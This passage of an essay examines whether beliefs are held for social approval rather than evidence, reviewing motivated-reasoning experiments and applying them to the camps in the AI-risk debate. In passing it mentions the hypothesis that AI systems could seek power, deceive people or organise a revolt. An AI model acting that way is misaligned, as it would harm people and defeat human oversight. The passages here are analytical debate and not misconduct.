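| Sincerely believes it because of social reward | Keeps the answer | Keeps the answer | Gradually changes the belief |
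| Sincerely believes it because of the evidence | Keeps the answer | Keeps the answer | Keeps the belief |

A researcher could give everyone the same report on an unfamiliar policy, then tell some people, chosen at random, that they will spend the next month working with supporters of the policy, and tell the rest that they will work with opponents. Before anyone met their new colleagues, she would question them in private and pay for accurate answers. The payment would discourage people from answering just to show support for a side, and asking early would keep their colleagues' arguments from influencing them. If the two groups still gave different answers, the likely cause would be the audience they expected.

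In one of several experiments that Malka and Adelman describe, Andrea Robbett and Peter Matthews paid people for correct answers to political questions. Some people won money if their own answer was right, while others won only if a majority of their group voted for the right answer. The gap between the parties' answers was about 5 percentage points when people decided alone and about 13 when they voted. This fits Hanson's and Caplan's claim that people are less careful when their own choice is unlikely to affect the result. But the experiment changed the cost of a wrong answer, not the approval that an answer would bring, and people may have changed their answers without changing their beliefs.

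Everyday surveys show a similar pattern. *Economic Evaluations and Partisan Faultfinding*, which uses daily Gallup polls, reports that Americans' answers about their own finances are less partisan than their answers about the national economy. People have to act on their beliefs about their own finances, but they also know much more about their finances than about the national economy, and either could explain the difference.

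Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay came closer to holding the evidence fixed. They found that American conservatives were more willing to accept that humans are changing the climate after learning of solutions that suited conservative principles. Those solutions aren't evidence about what causes the warming, so something else must have affected the answers. The conservatives might have expected approval from other conservatives, but they might equally have felt relieved that accepting the science wouldn't mean more regulation, a relief they could feel without ever discussing politics with anyone.

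Elizabeth Connors asked people to answer questions about the 2020 election as a member of their party would when trying either to impress fellow members or to disappoint them. People knew which answers would impress, so the social reward exists and they can see it. But this doesn't show that they believe those answers because of the reward.

The debating tournaments come closest to showing that an incentive can change sincere belief, but the two sides differed in the arguments they prepared as well as in their incentives. Tournaments are also short. The voter's friends can influence her for years, and an experiment that offered a few hours of strangers' approval could easily miss an effect that builds up slowly.

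## How to tell whether a belief is held for social reasons

Simler thinks that the way people treat a sincere crony belief can expose it, even though payment can't. He argues that some part of the mind must know, at least dimly, which beliefs are cronies, because it gives them special protection. Similarly, Robert's boss at Acme would soon have fired him if nobody there had known he was hired to please the mayor.

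*Crony Beliefs* lists five signs of this protection and adds strong emotion, which Simler considers the most telling. He offers them to readers who want to examine their own beliefs. Using them to judge opponents' beliefs works only if merit beliefs seldom show the same signs.

### Six signs

In the first weeks of an epidemic, a doctor may correctly believe that the disease is dangerous, and she needs to be right to treat her patients and protect herself. Her belief could still show all six signs.

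Simler's first sign that a belief is held for social reasons is that it is abstract and impractical, which leaves other people's approval as its main reward. But some beliefs that look abstract have practical consequences. Suppose a doctor's city has ten cases of a disease, and she believes the number doubles every three days. Nobody can see this in the street yet, but it implies more than 10,000 cases within a month (10 × 2¹⁰ = 10,240), so she orders oxygen now.

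People also give crony beliefs the benefit of the doubt. They have a social reason to want the belief to be true, so they judge evidence for it less strictly than evidence against it. The doctor also treats evidence unequally, but with good reason. If dozens of large studies have found the disease deadly and one small study finds it harmless, she will look for a mistake in the small one first.

Like Williams, Simler expects people to advertise beliefs they hold for social reward. But the doctor is just as vocal, because people have to hear a warning for it to protect them.

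Simler expects people to be overconfident in crony beliefs because groups value firm supporters more than wavering ones. In his analogy, Acme employs the mayor's nephew to win the mayor's favour, and the mayor would be unhappy if Acme always seemed about to fire him. Certainty also protects a belief from scrutiny it couldn't survive. But an observer has to know how good the evidence is before calling someone overconfident, since a doctor may be 99 per cent sure because the evidence justifies it.

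People who half know that a belief is false will be reluctant to bet on it, because they would lose money if they were wrong. The doctor might also refuse to bet, but because she thinks it indecent to profit from deaths. This sign also misses people who sincerely hold a belief for social reasons. A football supporter whose loyalty has convinced him that his team will win may bet on it every week.

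Finally, Simler expects people to feel proud of a crony belief, angry when someone challenges it and anguished at giving it up. But people can also feel strongly about a belief because a lot depends on whether it is true. The doctor is furious when a minister calls the disease harmless, because people who believe the minister may die. An engineer who learns that a bridge she approved is unsafe will be distressed, but she will still close it. Whether people accept a good correction is a better guide than how they feel about it.

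### How little a weak sign proves

Simler gives no figures for how often crony and merit beliefs show these signs. Suppose that 60 per cent of crony beliefs and 40 per cent of merit beliefs make their holders angry when challenged. Then among 100 beliefs of each kind, 100 provoke anger, and 60 of those are crony beliefs. If we first thought a belief was equally likely to be either kind, seeing anger should raise the chance that it is a crony belief from 50 to only 60 per cent.

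The result also depends on how common crony beliefs are on the subject. If only one belief in five is a crony, anger raises the chance that a given belief is one from 20 to 27 per cent (0.12 / 0.44).

Several weak signs can add up to a strong case if they are independent, meaning that among beliefs of the same kind, showing one sign makes a belief no more likely to show another. Each sign in this example multiplies the odds by 1.5 (0.6 / 0.4), so three independent signs would turn even odds into 3.4 to 1, or 77 per cent, and six would give 92 per cent. The odds can't be multiplied this way for confidence, talkativeness and anger, because people who care about a subject tend to show all three.

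In the extreme case, all the people who care deeply about a belief's subject, and only those people, are confident, vocal and easily angered. Suppose this level of care accompanies 60 per cent of crony beliefs and 40 per cent of merit beliefs. The three signs always appear together, so seeing all three is no more informative than seeing one. If crony and merit beliefs are equally common, a belief with all three signs has a 60 per cent chance of being crony. Treating the signs as independent would give 77 per cent, which is too high because it counts the same fact three times.

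### Different assumptions and different sources

Much of the suspicion that people hold beliefs for social reasons comes from patterns across groups rather than from how individuals behave. For example, we might be able to guess a voter's views on guns and climate change from her party. A desire for approval could explain this, but people in different parties also start from different assumptions and trust different sources, so they would disagree even if they all wanted only to be right.

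Suppose a government agency reports that a pesticide harms bees. Three readers each gave this a 50 per cent chance beforehand, but they have different opinions of the agency. All the figures are invented.

| Reader's opinion of the agency | Chance it reports harm if the pesticide is harmful | Chance it reports harm if the pesticide is harmless | Reader's belief in harm after the report |
|---|---|---|---|
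| It is usually right | 90% | 10% | 90% |
| It reports harm half the time, whatever the truth | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| It usually misleads people | 30% | 70% | 30% |

All three readers follow Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence. They started in agreement and read the same report, but now they disagree widely, and one of them has moved away from the report's conclusion. A researcher who knew only their answers might conclude that this reader was protecting his identity.

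Druckman and McGrath (2018), in *The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning In Climate Change Preference Formation*, argue that most research on climate opinions doesn't show whether people reject evidence because they dislike its conclusion or because they distrust its source. In one experiment they discuss, a message about the scientific consensus persuaded Democrats and poorly informed Republicans, but not well-informed Republicans. The well-informed Republicans may have rejected the message because they disliked its conclusion, which would be motivated reasoning, or because they already distrusted climate scientists. Druckman and McGrath claim only that results like this can't show how common motivated reasoning is, not that it is rare.

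Levy intended to blame irrationality for beliefs such as climate denial, but changed his mind while writing *Bad Beliefs* (2022). He now compares people who hold these beliefs to a traveller who reasons correctly but gets lost because pranksters have altered the tourist map.

Levy notes that people give more weight to a source that appears expert, agrees with other sources or shares their values. He calls these clues higher-order evidence, because they indicate how much to trust other evidence. Someone who uses them sensibly can still reach a false belief if unqualified people look like experts.

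This would explain why false beliefs cluster in groups even if nobody gains approval by holding them. It also makes Levy's view hard to tell apart from the social explanation, since both predict that people will usually agree with those around them.

### Skin cream and guns

In his best-known experiment, Dan Kahan tried to demonstrate identity-protective cognition. He agrees with Simler that ordinary people have a social stake in their beliefs about the climate but no practical one. But he, unlike Simler, expects social stakes to shape beliefs on only a few subjects. Americans don't divide by party over whether antibiotics cure bacterial infections, for example.

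In 2013, Kahan, Dawson and colleagues, in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, gave 1,111 American adults the results of an invented study. Some people read about a new cream for skin rashes, and others about cities that had banned carrying concealed handguns. They had to say whether the cream or the ban had made things better or worse. This table shows the kind of problem they faced, with simplified numbers:

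| | Rash got better | Rash got worse | Share who got better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 200 | 80 | 71% |
| Did not use it | 100 | 20 | 83% |

People who didn't use the cream were more likely to recover, but at a glance it seems to work because 200 is the biggest number. Participants saw the raw numbers without the percentages, and 59 per cent got the answer wrong. The researchers swapped the column headings for some participants, so that the same numbers supported the opposite conclusion.

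Participants also took a nine-question test of numeracy, the ability to reason with numbers. With the skin cream, numerate people did better and politics made no difference. With the gun ban, people did better when the right answer suited their politics. Kahan and colleagues estimated this advantage at 25 percentage points for people who got three numeracy questions right and 45 points for people who got seven right. They concluded that numerate people use their skill selectively, working through the numbers only when a quick glance doesn't give the answer they like.

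That conclusion became famous because it implies that education could make political disagreement worse, but it has not held up well. In *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) report that one independent team, in Australia, reproduced it, while several others failed or had mixed results. Kahan had blamed some of the failures on unrepresentative samples, so Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand consulted one of his co-authors about their sample of 2,355 Americans before repeating the test on gun control and four other disputed subjects.

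In the new study, people of all abilities were still 9.3 percentage points more likely to be right when the answer suited their politics, a smaller bias than before. Numerate people did better by the same amount whether or not the answer suited them, so numeracy no longer exaggerated the bias.

Even the basic bias doesn't appear in every study. *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning* (Maguire, Persson and colleagues, 2022) used similar tables about masks, vaccines and lockdowns, and found no clear difference between Democrats and Republicans among 1,114 participants. *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases* (Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues, 2025) found a bias when participants were asked whether Muslim prayer rooms increase support for extremism. Explaining how to do the calculation barely reduced the bias, but adding the percentages to the table reduced it substantially. People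 seem to rely on their politics mainly when the right answer is hard to see.

### Separating motive from prior belief

Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020) criticise the logic of such experiments in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*. In Kahan's method, which they call outcome switching, experimenters describe the same study as reaching either a welcome or an unwelcome conclusion. In another common method, experimenters describe the same policy as having the support of one party or the other. Both methods often change something besides what people want to believe.

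People check surprising results more carefully than expected ones, even when they have no stake in the answer. An accountant who reads that a corner shop sold a million loaves last week will check the sum without caring how many loaves it sold. A Republican who reads that a gun ban reduced crime may check the evidence because she dislikes the result, because it contradicts what she thinks she knows, or both.

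In Kahan's own data, people of average political views were 26 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when it showed that the ban had increased crime. Kahan and colleagues suggest that many participants, whatever their politics, expected a ban not to work. If so, an expectation can bias how people read a table even when they have no party line to defend.

Stagnaro and colleagues tried to separate the effect of politics from that of prior beliefs by also measuring what people already believed about each subject. People were 6 points more likely to be right when the correct answer matched their prior beliefs, and a further 8 points more likely when it matched their politics. If the survey measured prior beliefs only roughly, some of those 8 points could still be due to prior beliefs.

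Thaler (2020), in *The Fake News Effect*, used a cleverer design that makes prior beliefs irrelevant. He asked people to estimate statistics by giving a number that they thought the truth was equally likely to be above or below. Suppose a man answers 5 per cent for some crime statistic, and a source that may or may not be reliable then tells him that the truth is higher. Because he considers higher and lower equally likely, the message should not change how much he trusts the source. Yet people trusted sources more when the message suited their politics, on subjects including immigration, crime, climate change and gun laws. Differences in prior belief can't explain this, so motivated reasoning does sometimes occur.

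*Learning Together Slowly* (Hill 2017) measured how far people depart from Bayes' rule when they learn political facts. Participants judged whether a statement was true, and received a series of messages that they knew were right three times out of four. Someone who starts at 50 per cent and receives a message that the statement is true should move to 75 per cent. On average, people moved 73 per cent as far as the rule requires, measured in log odds, which would take the person in this example to about 69 per cent.

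Hill paid participants small sums for accuracy and told them how reliable the messages they received were. They learned almost perfectly from messages that agreed with their first opinion, and less from messages that contradicted it. Still, Democrats and Republicans moved towards the same correct answers, and partisans were no more biased than independents with the same initial beliefs. People reading real news aren't told how reliable it is, so Hill's results suggest that much political disagreement depends on whom people trust.

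Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, used more realistic information about proposals that Americans had recently voted on. Some participants learned which party's politicians supported a proposal before they read reasons for or against it, and others learned afterwards. If party loyalty distorts how people read the reasons, the party's position should influence them more when they learn it first, but the order made no difference. A party's support influenced people more than twice as much as a good reason did, but they apparently treated that support as a piece of information.

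The order did matter when participants had to argue for a randomly assigned side. Those arguing in favour were about 7 per cent more likely to support the proposal than those arguing against if they learned their side after reading the information. The gap was nearly 12 per cent if they learned it beforehand. This fits the findings from debating tournaments, where people persuaded themselves while preparing a case. Little and Nunnari suggest that activists and politicians, who argue for a living, may be more prone to motivated reasoning than ordinary voters.

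None of these experiments identifies approval as the motive. Thaler's participants might have trusted pleasant news because it was comforting.

### Why unrelated opinions come in bundles

Someone's opinion about guns often predicts their opinion about the climate, although neither has any bearing on the other. Many psychologists attribute such bundles to deep values, such as equality or respect for authority. *Strange Bedfellows* (Pinsof, Sears and Haselton, 2024) instead proposes that people choose allies and then defend them with whatever moral principle suits the case. On this account, a political coalition's opinions have little to do with each other because they support groups that have little in common.

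Exploring the Problem Space's *Are political beliefs the accidental byproduct of political alliances* quotes some examples. American conservatives tend to want more respect for authority, but think business owners should disobey regulations they consider unfair. They want people to be free to express political opinions at work, but don't want athletes to kneel during the national anthem. These opinions conflict as statements of principle, but make more sense as support for business owners and opposition to the athletes' cause. The theory that political beliefs are a byproduct of alliances applies to partisans on any side.

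In his dissertation, Pinsof (2018) tested the theory on data from the American National Election Study, a long-running survey of voters. The theory predicted opinions on every policy he examined better than people's general attitude to equality did.

Pietraszewski (2015), in *Constituents of political cognition*, found that people mentally sort others by party much as they sort them by alliance. Seeing people's party could weaken sorting by race, but did not weaken sorting by sex or age.

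Alliance theory predicts that bundles of beliefs will differ between countries and change when alliances do, whereas a theory of deep values predicts more stable bundles. But values are hard to rule out, because people may choose allies who already share their outlook. Brandt and Cassario discuss this problem in their commentary on alliance theory, *Distinguishing between Worldview Conflict and Shared Alliances*. Someone could also get their views on both guns and the climate from one newspaper they trust.

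### Five stronger tests

A good test gives a result that crony beliefs often produce and other beliefs seldom do. If 80 per cent of crony beliefs but only 10 per cent of merit beliefs would give a certain result, seeing it raises even odds to 89 per cent (0.8 / 0.9). These figures are invented too, but they show why one good test is worth more than several weak signs. Each of these five tests has a result that would count for social reward and one that would count against it:

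| Test | Counts for social reward | Counts against it | Other cause to rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the belief change with the audience? | Private belief moves towards the new audience's view without new evidence | Private belief stays the same | New companions supply new arguments |
| Does it follow the group when the group reverses? | Well-informed members switch too, and are as sure as before | They keep their old view until they see a good reason to change | The group's leaders have learned something |
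| Do logically unrelated beliefs travel together? | Bundles match alliances, and change when alliances change | One belief doesn't predict the other | One trusted source covers both subjects |
| Does the holder weigh evidence alike in both directions? | Welcome evidence counts for more than equally good unwelcome evidence | Both count equally | The holder wants comfort, not approval |
| Do higher personal stakes for accuracy change it? | The holder reconsiders evidence they already had, and the belief changes | The belief stays the same | The holder had never looked at the evidence |

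Researchers can test the effect of an audience by assigning people to new colleagues at random. Without an experiment, they could take people who disagree with most residents of a town and compare those who move there with those who stay at home but read its newspapers. If only those who move change their minds, approval is a more likely cause than information, though their neighbours could still have given them arguments that the newspapers leave out.

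When a group reverses its position, trust and social reward both predict that many members will follow. Druckman and McGrath describe an experiment in which people supported an American energy law if their own party endorsed it and opposed it if the other party did. But when the researchers told participants they would have to justify their opinion of the law, the endorsements stopped making a difference. Tappin and McKay (2026) also studied when people follow their party, in *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information*. According to the NOMIS Foundation's *Policy over party* (2026), clear information about a policy made people less likely to do so, while encouraging them to think harder had no measurable effect. People who follow their party only when they know little else may be using it as a source of information. Members who know the subject well and still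 switch as soon as the group does are better evidence of social reward.

To see how a bundle of beliefs can be detected, suppose that half of a population thinks gun bans reduce crime and half thinks humans are warming the climate. If the two beliefs were unrelated, about 25 people in 100 would hold both. If 40 do, something connects them. A researcher should then check whether the link survives among people who get their news on the two topics from different sources. She should also choose the topics before looking at the answers, because otherwise she could easily pick the few that divide the parties. McPhetres, Bago and Pennycook examined a wide range of controversial scientific issues and found very little partisan disagreement on most of them.

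A slight imbalance in how someone weighs evidence can have a large effect over time. Suppose a woman starts at 50 per cent and reads two equally good studies that point in opposite directions. Each should change her odds by a factor of three, so she should end where she began. If she gives the study she likes full weight and the other half weight (on the scale of log odds), she ends at 63 per cent. After five such pairs she is at 94 per cent, although the evidence as a whole favours neither side. To detect this, a researcher could ask her to rate each study's methods before she learns its result, then see whether she changes the rating afterwards. She might favour one side for comfort rather than social reward, so the researcher should also check whether the imbalance shrinks when her audience stops caring about the answer.

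When raising the stakes for accuracy, the stakes must be larger than the small payments researchers usually offer, and the person must be able to find out what is true. For example, a man might read several reports on flooding and dismiss them, as his friends do, then take a job in which he loses money whenever he underestimates flood damage. If he rereads the same reports and finds them convincing, his old opinion probably didn't depend on the evidence. If he had never read them before, he may just have had no reason to take an interest. Researchers need to follow the same people before and after their stakes change. Comparing them with people who already work in insurance would be misleading, because those who take flooding seriously may be more likely to choose that work.

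## Who says AI positions are held for social reasons, and what that would show

People on every side of the AI debate accuse their opponents of believing whatever pleases their friends or investors. Most accusers point to their opponents' friendships, funding and tone, which are weaker evidence than any of the five tests.

The accusations multiplied in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude. He had spent three years there and at OpenAI working on the research that makes large models capable. *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* (Duncan, 2026) quotes his resignation note, in which he wrote that the people building AI sincerely think it could kill everyone by 2030 and that "this is not a marketing stunt."

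### Three camps and the people outside them

Michel Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes* describes where the camps came from. Justen works at the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which he discloses receives money from Coefficient Giving, a foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy. The foundation has given more than $530 million to work on the risks of advanced AI, so his employer gets money from a major funder of one of the camps he describes.

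The people others call doomers trace their ideas to the Extropians, a 1990s mailing list for people who hoped technology would transform humanity. Yudkowsky joined as a teenager, and around 1998 he wanted to bring about superhuman AI as fast as possible. He later worried that nobody knew how to make it safe. His blog grew into LessWrong, a forum devoted to clear thinking. A second branch came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good. Justen calls the whole camp AI safety. Its concerns now range from child safety to engineered pandemics, so not everyone in it is a doomer.

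Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, began on Twitter in late 2022. Its best-known founder, who posted anonymously as BasedBeffJezos, described the growth of intelligence as the will of the universe. The investor Marc Andreessen popularised a milder version. Fewer people use the label now, but Justen thinks its outlook persists among the technology investors and officials around President Trump.

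The ethicists' camp grew out of mid-2010s research on fairness and bias at universities and AI companies. One of its leading figures, Timnit Gebru, studied bias at Google until the company fired her in 2020. Justen says the camp has since merged into a broader left-leaning coalition that he calls Bluesky AI, after the social network.

| Camp | Central claims | Where members meet | What seems to win approval |
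|---|---|---|---|
| Doomers | Advanced AI could kill everyone, and nobody yet knows how to control it | LessWrong, effective altruist groups | Careful argument, and taking the danger seriously |
| Accelerationists | Delay costs lives, and regulation protects large companies and gives governments too much power | X (formerly Twitter), technology investors' circles | Optimism, building things and provocative posts |
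| AI ethicists | AI already harms people through bias, exploitation and surveillance | The FAccT conference on fairness, research institutes, Bluesky | Documenting harm and standing up to powerful companies |

Justen says that each camp has its own status hierarchy, but the last column is an inference from what the camps publish and share. For example, Yudkowsky's list of reasons why AI will kill everyone is among the most upvoted posts in LessWrong's history. Readers may have upvoted it for its conclusion, its arguments or both.

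Many people fit none of these camps. The Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think AI will transform society as electricity did, without becoming a superintelligence. Many academic computer scientists doubt that human-level AI is near but don't share a passionate ideology about it. Some of Trump's supporters distrust technology companies and fear for jobs and family life. In a June 2026 interview with the podcast host Zershaaneh Qureshi, Jasmine Sun described "AI populists", who see AI as another way for corporate elites to gain power and mostly protest against data centres.

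*The "public debate" about AI is confusing for the general public* divides people into doomers, boosters and realists, and points out that on almost every important issue two of these groups agree against the third. Doomers and realists both think AI poses serious risks, realists and boosters both think extinction shouldn't be a big worry now, and boosters and doomers both think AI is improving extremely fast. These agreements would be hard to explain if people simply rejected whatever their rivals believed.

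### What the camps accuse one another of

Duncan, a software engineer, accuses the community around Yudkowsky of behaving like a cult. He calls Yudkowsky's followers apostles and alleges that the community produced salvation stories and abusive experiments. He thinks this history matters now that former members are asking the public to trust them about AI. Justen also mentions "a few cults along the way". But many people who fear extinction from AI never belonged to this community, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who helped invent the methods behind modern AI.

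Yudkowsky's own history doesn't fit a simple story of conformity either. The people he was talking to in 1998 were enthusiastic about superhuman AI, and he moved away from their view. Simler could say that Yudkowsky did this to stick out, but Simler's list of social motives is broad enough to explain nearly any belief.

Others suspect the doomers of helping AI companies make money. Ough (2026), in *Welcome to the AI doom wars*, reports the theory that Anthropic and OpenAI want to excite investors and frighten the public. Public fear would lead to regulation that only large companies could afford. Elon Musk, who owns a competing AI company, called the reaction to Coxon's resignation a "psy op". The researcher Parker Thayer found that doomers' accounts had spread Coxon's post in its first minutes. He linked them to funding networks backed by Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, who have both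 invested in Anthropic.

Moskovitz and Tallinn would say they invested to help steer a company that promised to be more careful than OpenAI. According to Justen, Moskovitz and his wife reportedly moved their stake, worth more than $500 million, into a nonprofit vehicle in early 2025. The early sharing is also weak evidence of a plan, because people who already feared extinction would have shared such a post quickly even without being paid.

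Accelerationists face a similar accusation. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, collected more than 10,000 tweets and sorted the attacks on AI safety into nine kinds, including calling effective altruism a "doomer cult" and linking AI safety to the "woke left". He found that much of the attack came from accounts tied to the White House, Andreessen's investment firm, others in the AI industry, and political groups working for the industry. He concludes that the accusation of running a paid campaign fits these critics as well as it fits the AI safety advocates they accuse.

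Johnston chose accounts that were already promoting the attacks, so his data can't show how common industry ties are among everyone who doubts the danger. He also found active critics with no known ties, including some on the left. To compare the camps fairly, someone would have to do the same tracing for the accounts that spread Coxon's post. Accelerationists also argue that if AI will cure diseases, people will die while they wait for it, and whether that is true doesn't depend on who funds them.

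A commercial interest is different from a social reward, though one person can have both. Suppose a fund manager owns shares in several AI companies. She needs to be right about whether they will make money, because she will lose money if they don't. She has less reason to be right about whether AI will cause a disaster in 20 years, since she can sell the shares before then, and she gains if lawmakers believe there is no danger. Her belief about profits is likely to be a merit belief, but her belief about safety could easily be a crony belief. The head of an institute that studies bias is in a similar position, and so is the director of a charity that raises money to prevent disasters, because donors give more when they are worried.

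The accusation of online display mainly targets e/acc, which began on social media and made deliberately provocative claims. Its founder posted anonymously at first, so his friends and colleagues couldn't admire him by name for the posts. But his followers could still reward the account, and people can care a great deal about a pseudonym's reputation.

Maréchal (2026), in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know About the Cult*, uses the word "cult" for people who believe that superintelligence is coming, including billionaires who want to build it quickly. She points out that Musk's company SpaceX used the prospect of superintelligence to attract investors. She also adopts TESCREAL, a label that Gebru and the writer Émile Torres coined for a bundle of beliefs that includes rationalism and effective altruism. The label therefore covers people who long for superintelligence as well as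 people who dread it. Because critics apply the word "cult" to both groups, its use doesn't show which group's forecast is wrong.

The accusation against ethicists is that they have adopted the opinions of their political allies. Justen himself gives this some support when he says that the camp's older concerns about bias and exploited workers now appear alongside complaints about water, energy, copyright and the decline of critical thinking. These are separate questions, since someone could be right that a facial recognition system makes more mistakes with black faces and wrong about how much water a data centre uses. Alliance theory would predict that the same people hold these views together.

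Ethicists can reply that these complaints all rest on the principle that companies shouldn't impose burdens on people who have no say. Their early findings also came before the coalition. In 2016, researchers reported racial bias in facial recognition and in tools used for prison sentencing, and anyone with the data could check their results. Johnston found people making the accusation of left-wing loyalty against AI safety too.

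People were suspicious of all three camps before these disputes began, as the title of *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* (2023) shows.

### Did companies invent the danger?

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander replies to three versions of the corporate theory in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026). In the first, companies call their products dangerous to make them sound powerful. In the second, they talk about extinction to distract people from present harms such as plagiarism. In the third, they want regulation that will keep out competitors.

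He first argues that experts outside the companies are just as worried. In 2024, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences, most of them academics with no company affiliation. More than half gave at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Seventy-two per cent wanted AI safety research to have a higher priority.

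Alexander also cites well-known individuals. Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn people about AI and put the chance of disaster between 10 and 50 per cent. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although this could have cost him $2 million in shares. Coxon probably gave up millions too. By contrast, Yann LeCun, who shared computer science's highest prize with Hinton and Bengio, runs an AI company worth $3 billion and says he isn't worried.

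The survey doesn't show that the researchers are right, or that they have no interest in the answer. Academics may also like to think that their field could decide humanity's future, and people who think AI is important may be more likely to go into it. But most of them would gain nothing from a rise in Anthropic's value.

Alexander's second argument is that Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, can't have invented the danger of superintelligence to sell a product, because he was discussing it years before he started making one. He talked about it with Yudkowsky and others in October 2013, when he didn't work in technology. In 2017, as an ordinary employee of OpenAI, he said on a podcast that he feared an arms race between AI developers and hoped they would cooperate. He also hired an adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of AI companies working with an international body similar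 to NATO. According to Hedley, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept asking how this would help the company raise money and win.

Finally, Alexander argues that such plots would be foolish because a company that frightens lawmakers can't control what they do next. Amid the alarm over Coxon's resignation, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a complete ban on superintelligence, which would hurt Anthropic as much as its competitors.

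Together these arguments make it very unlikely that companies invented the fear of extinction. They are weaker against the idea that companies now use a fear their leaders already had. A baker may have believed for years that wholemeal bread is healthy, but opening a bakery gives him a new reason to say so. We could test for such a motive by checking whether a company warns less when warnings threaten its sales.

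Alexander's evidence also leaves social motives open:

| Possible motive | Evidence against it | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Raising a company's value | Amodei gave the same warnings before he had a company | The company now publicises them because they help it |
| Keeping out competitors | Researchers with no company also worry | Leaders prefer the kinds of regulation that suit them |
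| Getting rich personally | Coxon and Kokotajlo put large sums at risk | They gained respect from people they admire |
| Standing among friends | Most of the worried academics were never part of Yudkowsky's circle | Friends influenced particular people, including some leaders |

The 2013 discussion is evidence against the first motive, because Amodei had no company to promote. But it is also evidence for the last, because he was talking to people who took the danger seriously and might think better of him for taking it seriously too. Likewise, a sincerely frightened person would give up shares, but doing so would also signal commitment.

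### Hanson's diagnosis: AI as an out-group

Hanson's own explanation for the fear of AI is partiality towards humans, and has little to do with companies or friends. After recording more than a dozen conversations about AI risk, he suggests in *AI Risk Convo Synthesis* that people disagree mainly because some see AI more strongly as "them" and humans as "us". He compares this to partiality towards one's own sex, race or country. People who feel such partiality usually think badly of outsiders' motives and exaggerate what members of each group have in common.

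Hanson points out that future humans will also differ from us. Human values have changed enormously over the centuries, and our descendants will take over our wealth and power, perhaps by force. Yet nobody demands a guarantee that they will share our values. He thinks evolution gave us a tendency to favour some groups over others, and that we wrongly apply it to anything that seems very different from us.

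Hanson's evidence is that people who fear AI most tend to expect AIs to be selfish, deceptive, quick to change and good at organising a revolt, and also to think AIs' experiences matter less. He finds this combination of opinions puzzling unless partiality explains it.

A single factual assumption could produce much of the same pattern. Someone who thinks AI minds will work very differently from ours has reason to expect that AIs' aims will differ too, that people will struggle to notice when AIs deceive them, and that AIs may have no experiences like ours. Hanson accepts that the causation can run both ways, and that seeing differences may make people partial.

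One of Hanson's readers makes the best reply, that AIs may have no values at all. The reader imagines a future in which automated factories build self-driving cars and no humans exist. Someone who thinks this would be a terrible loss isn't favouring one group over another, because there would be nobody else to favour. Hanson instead thinks companies will build early AIs to do human jobs, so the AIs will share many of our habits and values. They disagree about what AI will be like, and accusing one side of partiality doesn't help to settle that.

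Partiality might explain why people dislike an outcome without explaining why they expect it. Wanting one's grandchildren to survive, for example, is not a factual mistake. Hanson expects AIs to dominate the economy eventually, so he and a doomer could agree about much of what will happen but disagree about whether to welcome it.

Even if Hanson is right, his diagnosis doesn't make the fear of AI a crony belief, because people can prefer their own species without anyone else knowing or caring.

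### Pinker and Alexander

Steven Pinker has argued for years that stories about AI destroying humanity are implausible. On 20 September 2026, Alexander challenged him to a public debate, which Pinker later described as "with money on the line". Alexander said that Pinker had spent enough time calling people paranoid and should defend his position against someone who would argue back.

Pinker refused in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), saying that debates reward clever put-downs, reduce complicated questions to two sides and depend on who is in the audience. He agreed that bets can be useful, but thought people should bet on checkable predictions rather than on how an audience votes. In the experiment at debating tournaments, preparing a speech was enough to shift people's opinions, which is another reason for doubt.

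They argued more sharply about motive. Alexander had accused Pinker of saying, or promoting others who said, that men like Alexander fear AI only because they are male, and that people with "unconventional lifestyles" can't be trusted. Pinker replied that he had never criticised Alexander personally. He stood by his view that most doomer scenarios are preposterous, and said that attacking an idea is different from attacking the person who holds it.

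An earlier remark of Pinker's describes what doomers imagine about AI, but a reader could easily take it as also explaining why they imagine it. Commenters on *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* quote him as mocking the idea that a tool would develop "an alpha-male lust for domination". The commenters objected that he had missed the actual argument. Doomers think AI could seek power without lusting after it, because power would help it achieve almost any goal, just as money helps people with very different plans.

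Alexander replied in October with *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026). He agrees that debates are bad for finding the truth, but says he proposed one because he considered Pinker's public writing dishonourable and wanted to confront him about it. He openly admits this social motive, but it explains why he challenged Pinker, not why he believes AI is dangerous. His anger is only weak evidence that this is a crony belief.

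The letters also contain arguments unrelated to motive. Pinker says that doomers treat intelligence as a single quantity that can grow without limit, whereas any real system is good at some problems and bad at others. Alexander answers that each generation of OpenAI's GPT models has been more capable than the last, and that Pinker has repeatedly underestimated the next one. In 2022, for example, Pinker doubted that larger models would stop making mistakes such as getting simple sums wrong. GPT-4 could do such sums, and Alexander adds that a later OpenAI model has solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the mathematics of fluids. Those facts count against Pinker's forecasts whatever his motives.

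Pinker (2026) replied at length in November in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*. He noted that Alexander had put the chance of human extinction from AI between one in five and one in three, and dismissed such figures as "moods with decimal points". That phrase comes close to a claim about motive, because it treats the numbers as expressions of feeling rather than estimates.

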